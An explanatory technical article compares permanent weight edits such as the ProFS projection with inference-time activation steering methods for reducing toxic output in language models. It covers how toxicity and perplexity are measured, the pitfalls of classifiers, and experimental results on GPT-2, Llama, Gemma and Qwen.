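# Permanent weight edits and inference-time activation steering for reducing toxic text in language models

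## Toxic text, weights and activations

A language model continues text. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Developers train these models on huge collections of web pages, some of them abusive, and the models can then produce abuse themselves. Researchers call text toxic if it is insulting, hateful, threatening or obscene, and they usually detect it with an automatic classifier. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) showed that harmless half-sentences from the web were sometimes enough to make a model produce toxic text.

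Developers can reduce toxic text by filtering the training data, retraining the model at length, blocking words or adding instructions to the prompt. They can also edit a trained model's weights or steer its activations. Weights are the stored numbers that the model uses for every input, and a weight edit permanently changes some of them. Activations are the intermediate vectors that the model computes for a particular input. Activation steering changes these vectors each time the model runs and leaves the weights as they are.

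### One token through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, and GPT-2 medium, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient one to examine. It is tiny by present standards (355 million weights), but much of the research on toxicity uses it. It has 24 layers, and its main vectors are 1,024 numbers long. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave it the prompt "You are such a piece of". This section follows the last token, "of", through the model.

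The model first looks up "of" in its embedding matrix, a stored table with one row of 1,024 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 then adds a stored vector for the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The blocks in each layer read from the stream and add to it, but the stream itself does no processing.

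Each layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which some papers call a feed-forward network. The attention block contains several heads, each of which compares the vector for "of" with the vectors at this and earlier positions, turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, and mixes information from those positions in those proportions. The attention output matrix, $W_O$, converts the heads' mixtures back into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which the block adds to the residual stream. This lets "You" and "piece" influence the model's prediction after "of".

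The MLP block looks at one position only. An up-projection matrix expands the vector to 4,096 numbers, a simple non-linear function $g$ acts on each of them, and a down-projection matrix brings the result back to 1,024. With $h$ for the residual stream and LN for layer normalisation, a rescaling of the copy that the block reads, the step is

$$h \leftarrow h + W_{\text{down}}\; g\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{LN}(h)\big).$$

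Much of the work on toxicity relies on another reading of this formula, in which the block's output is a sum of the down-projection matrix's 4,096 columns, each multiplied by one of the 4,096 intermediate numbers: $\sum_i m_i v_i$. The columns $v_i$ are weights, while the multipliers $m_i$ are activations and depend on the prompt. So a model can store a column that pushes strongly towards obscenity and still write clean text, as long as the multiplier for that column stays near zero.

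After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream $h$ again and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes these steps as $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h))$.

| Step | Weights (same for every prompt) | Activations (new for every prompt) |
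|---|---|---|
| Embedding | embedding matrix | first value of the residual stream |
| Attention | query, key and value matrices; output matrix $W_O$ | attention proportions; each head's output |
| MLP | up-projection; down-projection | the 4,096 multipliers; the block's output |
| Prediction | unembedding matrix $W_U$ | token scores and probabilities |

Elhage and colleagues point out that anything a block adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later block cancels it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Changing the stream itself, or the matrices that write to it, can therefore change what the model generates next.

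### The same prompt, steered and edited

GPT-2 medium ranks "sh\*t" as the most likely next token after "You are such a piece of", ahead of "work", "trash" and "garbage". Lee and colleagues chose one column of the down-projection in layer 19 whose direction matches a list of swear words. While the model ran, they subtracted a constant multiple of that column from the residual stream in the last layer. This made "work" the most likely next token, with "sh\*t" second.

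Activation steering changes a model's activations while it generates text. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) breaks the usual procedure into three steps: choose a concept, compute a direction in activation space that represents it, and add that direction to the activations at chosen layers during generation. Researchers often compute this direction, called the steering vector, as the difference between the model's average activations on toxic and non-toxic examples. Additive steering adds or subtracts the same multiple of the vector whatever the input. Projection removes only the part of an activation $h$ that lies along the steering vector. For a steering vector $v$ of length one, it replaces $h$ with $h - v(v^\top h)$, which leaves $h$ unchanged if it has no component in that direction. Both methods leave the stored model unchanged, but the extra code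 has to run every time the model generates text.

A weight edit changes the model before it receives the prompt. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) estimates a few toxic directions from pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. (DPO, direct preference optimisation, is a training method that makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.) It then replaces each down-projection matrix $W$ in the upper layers with $(I-P)W$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $P$ projects onto the toxic directions. After the edit, the MLP blocks in those layers cannot add anything along the toxic directions for any prompt, although the attention blocks still can. The edit is made only once, and the edited model loads and runs like the original, with no additional code.

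Some steering operations can be folded into a model, which means rewriting them as changes to its weight matrices or bias terms (stored vectors that a block adds whatever its input). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that recent model families such as Llama leave out bias terms, so folding cannot rely on changing them in those models.

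### How researchers measure toxicity

A toxicity experiment needs prompts and a way of scoring what the model writes after them. A large share of papers take their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset by Gehman and colleagues. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each of four toxicity bands, and cut every sentence in half. The first half, about twelve tokens on average, became the prompt. Around 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic. Toxic sentences are rare online, so Gehman and colleagues deliberately included far more of them than a random sample would contain.

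For each prompt, Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. They reported the expected maximum toxicity (the worst score among the 25, averaged over prompts) and the toxicity probability (the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or higher). Later papers often report the average score over all outputs instead, or a toxicity rate, the share of all outputs above a threshold. These metrics can differ widely for the same model. If one of a prompt's 25 continuations scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the maximum is 0.9 and the prompt counts toward the toxicity probability, but the toxicity rate is 4% and the average score is 0.13.

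Many detoxification papers use only the challenge subset, the 1,225 prompts that drew at least one continuation with a score of 0.9 from each of the five unmodified models Gehman and colleagues tested. Some of these prompts are abusive, while others look innocent but end in an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase such as "full of". Lee and colleagues and Uppaal and colleagues both use 1,199 such prompts. Because the subset was selected for drawing toxic text, scores on it are little guide to how often a model would insult someone in ordinary use. The prompts are also half-sentences, which people don't usually send to a chat assistant.

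The scores come from a classifier, and the early standard was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Under its definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues checked samples by hand and agreed with the classifier on 88% of web documents but only 80% of GPT-2's output, so it was somewhat less reliable on the kind of text these experiments produce.

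Perspective scores also change over time. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing each change. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Two papers that used Perspective in different years may therefore have measured toxicity differently. Nobody will be able to check this after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

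Detoxify, a set of open models from the company Unitary, is the common alternative. Anyone can download it, keep a fixed version and run it locally. It seems to rank outputs much as Perspective does. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) compared the two on a sample of text from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and found nearly identical rankings. But the scores themselves can differ. For unmodified GPT-2 medium on the challenge subset, Lee and colleagues report 0.453 with Perspective, and Uppaal and colleagues report 48% with Detoxify. Thresholds also vary, with many papers counting an output as toxic above 0.5 and *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) using 0.6.

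Detoxify's scores depend heavily on vocabulary. According to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, a comment with swear words will probably score as toxic whatever its tone or intent, even if it is self-mocking. Detoxify also barely separates texts at the top of its scale. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) found a wide range of toxic passages clustered just below the maximum score of 1, so a method that turns vicious output into merely crude output may improve the score only slightly. Classifiers of this kind have also tended to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English. A model could in principle improve its score by avoiding those subjects and dialects, which would be undesirable.

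Human raters can catch some of this. For *CausalDetox* (2026), raters scored 60 continuations separately for toxicity and fluency, without knowing which model wrote each one. Such ratings are slow to collect, and most figures in this field come from classifiers alone.

### Two measurements called perplexity

A model that produces gibberish will usually get an excellent toxicity score. The name for this is pseudo-detoxification: measured toxicity drops because the output has become repetitive or meaningless. Papers therefore report some measure of text quality next to toxicity, most often perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

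$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average about as uncertain as if it had to choose evenly among 20 tokens. Lower is usually better.

The formula can be applied with different predicting models and different texts, and the papers use the same name for two quite different measurements. In the first, researchers test the modified model on a fixed reference corpus, typically WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to check whether it can still predict ordinary prose. For a steered model, they have to keep the steering switched on during the measurement, because steering does not change the stored weights.

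In the second arrangement, a different model scores how predictable the modified model's generated text is. Uppaal and colleagues use the larger GPT2-XL for this when they compare several detoxification methods. This measures the text that users would see, but repetitive text can score too well, because a phrase that has already appeared five times is very easy to predict. The reference-corpus measurement doesn't use the modified model's own output, so it can miss damage that appears only when the model continues a provocative prompt.

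Perplexity on WikiText-2 is not comparable with perplexity on a model's own output. Uppaal and colleagues report 29.7 and 18.5, respectively, for unmodified GPT-2 medium. Results on the same corpus also differ between papers. Lee and colleagues report 21.7 for the same model on WikiText-2, perhaps because they used a different portion of the corpus or fed it to the model in different lengths. The useful measure is therefore the change from the unmodified model within a single paper. For larger models, Uppaal and colleagues also run seven standard tests of reading comprehension and reasoning, which can detect a loss of ability that perplexity might not show.

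### Toxic text is not the same as harmful help

"Detoxification" can mean removing offensive language or preventing harmful answers. Uppaal and colleagues politely asked an edited model how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi network without consent. A helpful answer would assist a crime, but a toxicity classifier would probably pass it because it would contain no insult or obscenity. They also asked about the history of a common swear word. A good answer would be harmless, but it would have to print the word, which may be enough for a classifier to flag it.

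Toxic text is defined by how the output is worded, whereas harmful compliance is defined by what the output helps someone do. The usual remedy for harmful compliance is refusal, which experiments measure by counting how often a model declines harmful requests. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) has "detoxification" in its title but counts unsafe responses, using a safety classifier that agreed with human annotators in at least 95% of cases. Hartmann and colleagues criticize the reverse confusion, in which authors base claims about the safety of language models on a toxicity score.

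The distinction matters because some of the most detailed experiments on steering and weight editing concern refusal. These experiments are good evidence about how the methods work, such as whether an edit and a steering operation have the same effect, but much weaker evidence about how much either method would reduce insults.

### What someone choosing needs to know

Weight edits and activation steering can be compared by how much they reduce toxicity, on which models and according to which classifier. They can also be compared by how much they damage fluency, knowledge and general usefulness when the reduction is large enough to matter. Because a deployed model rarely has only one modification, it also matters whether detoxification interferes with other changes, such as those that make the model more truthful or more willing to refuse.

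Another concern is whether the change can be reversed. A developer or an attacker may want to switch it off, and later fine-tuning (further training for a new purpose) may undo it unintentionally. Ostermann and colleagues include three of these concerns (specificity, composability and reversibility) among their eight criteria for comparing ways of adapting a model. Their list does not include control, meaning who can apply, inspect or remove the change once the model is on a company's servers or a stranger's computer.

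## Steering activations away from toxic text at inference

To steer a model away from toxic text, a developer has to collect examples, extract a steering vector from them, and choose where in the model, at which tokens and how strongly to apply it. The developer then has to test the steered model for both toxicity and text quality.

### From examples to a steering vector

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced ActAdd, which builds a steering vector from only two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". ActAdd runs the model on both prompts and subtracts one set of residual-stream activations from the other at a chosen layer. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it to the stream at the start of the user's prompt. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are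 so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

The effect on toxicity was small. On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the average Perspective score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for Meta's OPT-6.7B and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3 8B. The perplexity of OPT's output rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

Later methods average over many pairs, so that the peculiarities of any one pair matter less. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, describe the whole procedure for GPT-2 large (774 million weights). They had the model write 10,000 texts without a prompt and kept the 500 that Perspective scored as most toxic. GPT-4 then rewrote each one politely with the same meaning. Li and colleagues dropped pairs in which the model found one text much more probable than the other, because the difference might then reflect fluency instead of toxicity. They put a short label in front of each text, ran a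 random selection of pairs through the model, recorded the output $h$ of every attention head and averaged the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i^{\text{toxic}}) - h(x_i^{\text{non-toxic}})\big).$$

Some papers, including this one, subtract in the other order and then add the vector where this formula would have them subtract it.

The choice of examples made a large difference. In a test on 100 prompts, the expected maximum toxicity was 0.203 when the steering vector was built from the model's own toxic texts and 0.327 when it was built from ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences paired with human rewrites. The ParaDetox vector also disturbed the text less (perplexity 32.1 against 39.4), so its effect may have been weaker overall at the same setting. Careful pairing mattered much less, as the expected maximum toxicity was 0.216 when Li and colleagues compared the model's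 own toxic texts with unrelated clean ones.

The results also depended on where the steering was applied. Steering the MLP blocks instead of the attention heads gave a toxicity of 0.404 and a perplexity of 148, both worse. Developers usually find the best layer by trying many. Turner and colleagues found that the effect of a wedding-topic vector in GPT-2 XL peaked at layer 6 and then declined. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, at about layer 26 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion, but did not test toxicity.

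Steering methods also differ in where they change activations. ActAdd changes them only at the first few token positions, while other methods change them at every token, only at generated tokens, or only at the latest token.

With its final settings, DESTEIN reduced GPT-2 large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.557 to 0.203, while the perplexity of its output rose from 27.3 to 37.8. On Llama 2 7B, toxicity fell from 0.539 to 0.296 and perplexity rose from 17.7 to 29.2. On Llama 2 13B, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 55.7% to 53.0%. Mean-difference steering can therefore remove a lot of measured toxicity from models of this size, but it also noticeably worsens their performance on other measures.

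### Addition and projection

Once the developer has a vector $v$ pointing from non-toxic to toxic, additive steering replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. Papers scale $v$ differently before they apply $\alpha$. Herbster and colleagues use the gap between the averages of the two classes, *CausalDetox* uses the typical spread of a head's activations, and *Breaking Bad Tokens* uses the largest activation in a training set. A strength of 5 in one paper therefore has nothing to do with a strength of 5 in another.

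Projection removes only the part of $h$ that lies along the toxic direction. Herbster and colleagues use a more general form,

$$h' = h - (\hat v^\top h - s)\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length one. This moves the component along $\hat v$ to a target value $s$, and plain projection is the case $s = 0$.

Suppose the activation for one token has a component of 6 along the toxic direction, and the activation for a harmless token has a component of 1. Additive steering that subtracts 5 changes these to 1 and −4. The first token now has the harmless token's original value, but the harmless token has moved to a value that the model may rarely have produced in training. Projection changes both components to 0, so the harmless token moves by only 1.

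Projection can still disturb non-toxic text because it sets the component to zero, which isn't necessarily a normal value. If non-toxic text typically has a component of 3, projection removes that harmless component. Setting $s$ to the non-toxic average avoids most of this disturbance.

### Toxification Reversal

A fixed vector comes from examples the developer collected in advance. In *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023) instead compute a new vector for every token the model generates. Their method relies on the fact that a model becomes more toxic when the prompt includes a statement that toxic text follows.

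For each new token, the model runs twice. In the first pass, it receives two copies of the text so far. One copy begins with "The following text is abusive, harmful, negative, obscene, racist, rude and toxic:", and the other with a similar sentence promising kind, polite and respectful text. For every attention head, the method takes the head's output at the last token, before the output matrix $W_O$, and subtracts the polite version from the toxic version:

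$$\Delta = z^{\text{toxic prefix}} - z^{\text{polite prefix}}.$$

In the second pass, the model receives the text with no prefix. At the last token, each head's output $z$ becomes

$$z' = z - \lambda_{\text{norm}}^{0.4}\,\lambda_{\text{sim}}^{0.6}\,\Delta .$$

The factor $\lambda_{\text{norm}} = 1 + \lVert\Delta\rVert$ is larger for heads that react strongly to the difference between the prefixes. The factor $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ is one plus the cosine similarity between $z$ and the head's output at the end of the toxic prefix, or one if the similarity is negative. The method then rescales the outputs of all the heads in a layer so that their total length is the same as before. The model picks its next token from this second pass, and the process repeats for the following token.

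GPT-2 large generated 25 continuations of each prompt. Steering reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 38.2% to 17.5% among 7,785 non-toxic prompts, and from 84.2% to 62.5% among 2,122 toxic prompts. Perplexity rose by about two points in both cases. Leong and colleagues scored toxicity with a classifier they had trained to imitate Perspective.

They also traced one example through the layers. The prompt was a character's line ending in "I'm going to". At each layer, they read the probabilities of 14 violent verbs as the next word from the residual stream and added them up. In the unsteered model, the sum reached almost 100% at layer 24 and ended above 20%. With steering, it was close to zero from about layer 16. The steered continuations included "hug you" and "ask for a raise". The layer-by-layer result agrees with another of their experiments, in which switching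 off the steering in the lower 16 of the 36 layers made little difference to toxicity.

Toxification Reversal needs no collected examples, but it can remove only the kinds of toxicity that the prefix brings out. It is also slower than steering with fixed vectors. When Li and colleagues timed 100 continuations of 20 tokens on GPT-2 large, it increased running time by 73%, compared with 14% for their own fixed vectors. It also transferred badly to larger models. On Llama 2 7B, it reduced expected maximum toxicity modestly, from 0.539 to 0.413, but raised perplexity from 17.7 to 84.0. Li and colleagues ran it as a competitor to their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase in perplexity.

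### Choosing which attention heads to steer

Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and most of them probably have little to do with toxicity. Inference-Time Intervention, an earlier method for making models more truthful, trains a simple classifier on each head's output and steers the heads whose classifiers are most accurate. But a head can carry information about toxicity without influencing what the model writes, so *CausalDetox* tries to select heads that do influence the text.

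Its criterion is the probability of necessity and sufficiency: the probability that the text would be toxic with a feature present and would not be toxic with it absent. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so the method estimates a lower bound from ordinary data. It summarises what the heads have in common on each example, such as the topic and style, in a vector $c_i$. It then fits a linear model that predicts toxicity from a head's output $z_i$ and from $c_i$, with coefficients $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The head's score is

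$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(a_i^2 + 2a_i b_i\big), \qquad a_i = \beta^\top(z_i - \bar z),\quad b_i = \gamma^\top(c_i - \bar c),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prediction error. So a head scores highly if variation in its output accounts for much of the predicted toxicity, especially when the shared context points the same way. The word "causal" depends on the assumption that $c_i$ captures everything the heads share. *CausalDetox* acknowledges this and offers the score as a principled way of selecting heads, with no claim to have identified the model's full causal structure.

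The experiments used sentence pairs with matched meanings, one toxic and one not, and steered each selected head along its mean difference. On pairs derived from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech, Llama 3 8B's average Detoxify score was 0.250 without steering, 0.208 with heads chosen by classifier accuracy and 0.183 with heads chosen by the causal score. Perplexity rose from 13.0 to 19.4 with the heads chosen by accuracy and stayed at 13.0 with those chosen by the causal score. Choosing heads by the causal score also gave the lowest toxicity for the other three models, all with about 7 billion weights, and on both other datasets. Some of the gaps were small, such as 0.379 against 0.364 for Llama 3 8B on ParaDetox, where the variation between runs was larger than the difference.

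Two human raters agreed that steering reduced toxicity. They judged 24.0% of unsteered outputs toxic, compared with 20.3% of outputs steered with the accuracy-based heads and 18.4% of those steered with the causal heads. The difference between the two steering methods is about one text in the sample of 60.

*CausalDetox* also proposes a local steering vector, since a single global one may be too crude if racist insinuation and plain swearing lie in different directions. The local version averages the differences from the stored pairs most similar to the current input, weighting the closest pairs more heavily, and mixes the result with the global vector in a three-to-one ratio.

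| Llama 3 8B, ToxiGen pairs, 36 heads | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.250 | 13.0 |
| One global vector | 0.183 | 13.0 |
| 64 nearest pairs | 0.236 | 15.9 |
| 128 nearest pairs | 0.222 | 14.8 |
| 256 nearest pairs | 0.173 | 14.8 |

The local vector beat the global one only with the largest neighbourhood, where the margin was 0.010 and perplexity was higher. Smaller neighbourhoods should have matched the input best but did worse, perhaps because an average over 64 pairs is too noisy. The lookup also slows down every request. Based on these figures, most developers would do better with the global vector.

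### Steering along sparse autoencoder features

A mean difference mixes everything that distinguishes the two sets of examples. Sparse autoencoders can pick out narrower directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction, called a feature, corresponds to one recognisable concept.

*Breaking Bad Tokens* used publicly available autoencoders with about 25,000 features for GPT-2 Small and either 16,000 or 65,000 for Gemma-2-2B. It identified toxic features by feeding in a list of profane and derogatory terms, selecting the features that activated most often or most strongly, and discarding irrelevant ones by hand, which left three to eight per layer. The simplest intervention, setting a toxic feature to zero, lowered average Detoxify scores by about 0.14 on GPT-2 Small and by 0.05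 to 0.08 on Gemma. Subtracting a multiple of the feature's direction from the residual stream worked better, reducing Gemma's score to 0.11 at high strength.

Gemma's toxicity was on average 0.062 higher with a dictionary of 65,000 features than with one of 16,000, because the larger dictionary split one broad toxic feature into several narrow ones. Steering along the sum of the narrow features almost closed the gap. This makes narrow directions much less appealing for reducing toxicity, since a vector that suppresses only one kind of swearing will miss other kinds of toxic text.

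The steered Gemma seemed to keep its knowledge of offensive language. When the team asked the chat version about the history of a swear word or why racial slurs are harmful, it answered much as before, with some of the offensive words garbled or censored. This evidence is only suggestive because the team checked by reading a handful of answers.

### Gating the steering by input

Additive steering makes the same change to the activations whether the model is writing a recipe or is about to produce an insult, so steering strong enough to prevent the insult may also make the recipe worse.

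In one example from *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) used bananas as a stand-in for toxic content. They steered a model away from bananas, then gave it the beginning of an unrelated fairy tale about an old man with two sons. Under constant additive steering, the model continued with a remark about creating an instance of a class in a computer program. With their gate, and at twice the strength, it continued with an old man who had many children and loved them very much.

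A gate is a rule or a small classifier that decides when to steer and how much. Theirs is a logistic regression at each steered layer, which turns the activation into a number between 0 and 1:

$$g(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta^\top h + b)}}.$$

The steered activation is a mixture of the original activation and the output of the steering method $T$, $h' = (1-g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h)$. For additive steering this simplifies to $h' = h - g(h)\,\alpha v$. Tokens that look toxic get nearly the full steering, while those that look harmless get almost none.

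Training needs three sets of sentences, and 32 in each were enough. Toxic and non-toxic sentences determine the steering vector, and a second non-toxic set, the controls, is used to train the gate not to steer such text. Because individual tokens are unlabelled, the gate is trained on the average activation of each sentence and then applied token by token.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared gated and constant steering. They used the strength that gave the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. The figures below are for mean-difference steering on prompts designed to draw out toxic text.

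| Toxicity of output | No steering | Constant | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The gate allows stronger steering because most harmless text is no longer affected by it. The gate helped the Qwen models most. It helped Gemma less because constant steering already caused little harm there.

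Steering adds negligible computation, about $2d$ arithmetic operations per token at each steered layer for vectors of $d$ numbers. The main drawback is that the gate can steer when it should not or fail to steer when it should.

Gated steering can miss text that needs steering. *Breaking Bad Tokens* compared constant steering with two gated versions. One steered the whole input if any token activated a toxic feature beyond a threshold, and the other steered only the tokens that crossed the threshold. On GPT-2 Small, both were less effective than constant steering, and the token-level gate left toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than the input-level one. Many challenge prompts are harmless incomplete sentences, so a token-level gate may have nothing toxic to detect until the model has already started an insult. On Gemma, both gates came close to constant steering.

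A gate can also open on harmless text. Herbster and colleagues tested two gated methods for honesty. One moves the activation of every token on the wrong side of a boundary to a fixed target. On Llama-3.3-70B, the activations for ordinary test questions lay near or beyond the boundary, so the gate kept opening and the model did worse on general benchmarks. The other method moves a token's activation in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so borderline tokens barely change, and the model's abilities stayed largely intact.

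Steering with a poor gate can leave more toxic output than steering constantly. At the same limits on perplexity and MMLU, a competing method that makes a single yes-or-no decision left Gemma 2 2B with 14.1% toxic output, against 4.5% for constant steering. A developer who adds a gate therefore also has to test it on harmless text that resembles what users will write, including some about sensitive subjects.

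### What too much strength looks like

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, constant steering along one feature in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small brought toxicity almost to zero at strengths of 2 and above, better than every method it was compared with. But GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, rated nearly all the outputs incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above, so this is pseudo-detoxification. Gemma-2-2B stayed about as fluent as before under the same treatment. Gemma is larger and its autoencoder is of a different type, and the experiment does not show which difference explains the result.

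The collapse barely showed on general benchmarks. At a strength of 2.5, GPT-2 Small's largest drop on any test was about 6%, and most of its other scores hardly changed. In these tests, a model chooses between given answers, so it can pass them even if it can't write a sentence. GPT-2 Small also scores not far above chance on several of them, so those scores have little room to fall.

*CausalDetox* gives numbers for the same effect in larger models. Fluency here is GPT-4o-mini's rating from 0 to 2, on the ParaDetox data.

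| Model and number of heads | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 72 heads | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B, 18 heads | 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 7B, 72 heads | 5 | 0.411 | 12.6 | 1.97 |
| | 10 | 0.439 | 17.1 | 1.88 |

The two models that had stopped writing properly had the lowest toxicity scores. Mistral stopped writing properly when 18 heads were steered at a strength of 5, while Qwen remained fluent at 10 and was slightly more toxic than at 5. A setting that works on one model therefore doesn't predict what will work on another, and a sudden fall in toxicity as the strength increases is a reason to check that the outputs are still fluent.

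Damage can also build up over a conversation. Herbster and colleagues had a steered copy of Llama-3.3-70B talk to an unsteered copy for five or ten turns, and counted how often the steered copy reused sentences and four-word sequences from earlier turns. All long conversations contain some repetition, but constant steering produced the most. In the ten-turn conversations, where the steering was towards compassion, coherence also declined from turn to turn. The method that moves tokens in proportion to their distance from the boundary produced the least repetition. When it steered towards honesty, repetition was close to that of an unsteered model with a system prompt for honesty.

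Nobody has shown that steering against toxicity has the same effect over a conversation, but the standard toxicity experiments would not detect it, because they stop after about 20 tokens and repetitive text can score well on perplexity. A developer who plans to steer a chat model should run conversations of realistic length and count repeated phrases.

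## Editing the weights to reduce toxic text

A developer has to decide which weights to edit, and how, before the model receives any prompt. Most methods edit the down-projection matrices of the MLP blocks. Each block adds the columns of its matrix to the residual stream in varying amounts.

The simplest edit would be to find the columns that push towards toxic text and delete them. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on GPT-2 medium's last-layer activations, then looked for the columns that aligned most closely with the classifier's toxic direction. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed the 500 most toxic columns by setting their multipliers to zero. The average toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba.

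One reason is that multipliers can be negative. A column in layer 20 of Qwen3-0.6B promotes harmless fragments such as "adjacent" when its multiplier is positive, but swear words when it is negative. The model can therefore build a toxic direction from columns that seem harmless. Removing that direction from every column prevents this, at least within the edited blocks.

### ProFS: a projection computed from text pairs

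The projection edit by Uppaal and colleagues is called ProFS, short for Projection Filter for Subspaces. It needs pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts, usually 500 pairs. The non-toxic texts come from WikiText-2, and a language model wrote a toxic variant of each. ProFS runs all the texts through the unmodified model and records one vector per text at each layer it will edit. It then takes four steps in each of those layers.

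**Subtract the pairs.** ProFS stacks the vectors for the toxic texts as the rows of a matrix $X^+$ and those for the non-toxic texts as the rows of $X^-$, and computes $T^0 = X^+ - X^-$. Uppaal and colleagues justify this with a simple model of what the vectors contain:

$$x^+ = a^+\mu + Bf + Cg + u^+, \qquad x^- = a^-\mu + Cg + u^-.$$

Here $\mu$ is a direction common to all text, $Cg$ is the context that the two texts share, and $u^+$ and $u^-$ are noise. Only the toxic text has the component $Bf$, a mixture of the toxic directions in the columns of $B$. Subtraction cancels the shared context but not all of $\mu$, because the two texts can contain different amounts of it.

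**Remove the corpus mean.** ProFS estimates $\mu$ as the average of the non-toxic vectors and projects it out of every row:

$$T = T^0\left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\right).$$

This step is called centring. Uppaal and colleagues multiplied $\mu$ by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes, and found commas, "and", "the" and "in". Removing this direction from a model therefore takes away much of its ability to write grammatically.

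ProFS finds the main directions with singular value decomposition, which writes $T$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are directions in activation space, ordered by how much of the differences between the pairs they account for. In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the first two mostly promote swear words and insults, while the third and fourth promote topic words such as "disclaimer", "Opinion", "nation" and "empire". ProFS therefore keeps the top $k = 2$ directions for GPT-2 medium. For the larger models, which have 6 to 7 billion weights, it keeps 10.

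**Project them out of the weights.** With $P = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^\top$, ProFS replaces the down-projection matrix $W$ with

$$W' = (I-P)W = W - \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,(v_i^\top W).$$

Each term in the last sum is a column vector times a row vector, so for GPT-2 medium the change to a layer consists of two rank-one edits. Computing and applying them took about 16 seconds on one graphics card.

### What the choices in ProFS do

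Uppaal and colleagues varied the centring, the layers and the number of pairs on GPT-2 medium. They measured toxicity as the Detoxify score on the challenge prompts, and perplexity on WikiText-2. The standard version uses centring, 500 pairs and layers 15 to 24.

| Version of the edit | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 48.00% | 29.70 |
| Standard | 26.83% | 32.50 |
| No centring | 9.91% | 94.89 |
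| Layers 10–20 | 32.04% | 30.37 |
| Layers 5–15 | 44.81% | 30.06 |
| Layers 1–10 | 74.63% | 38.41 |
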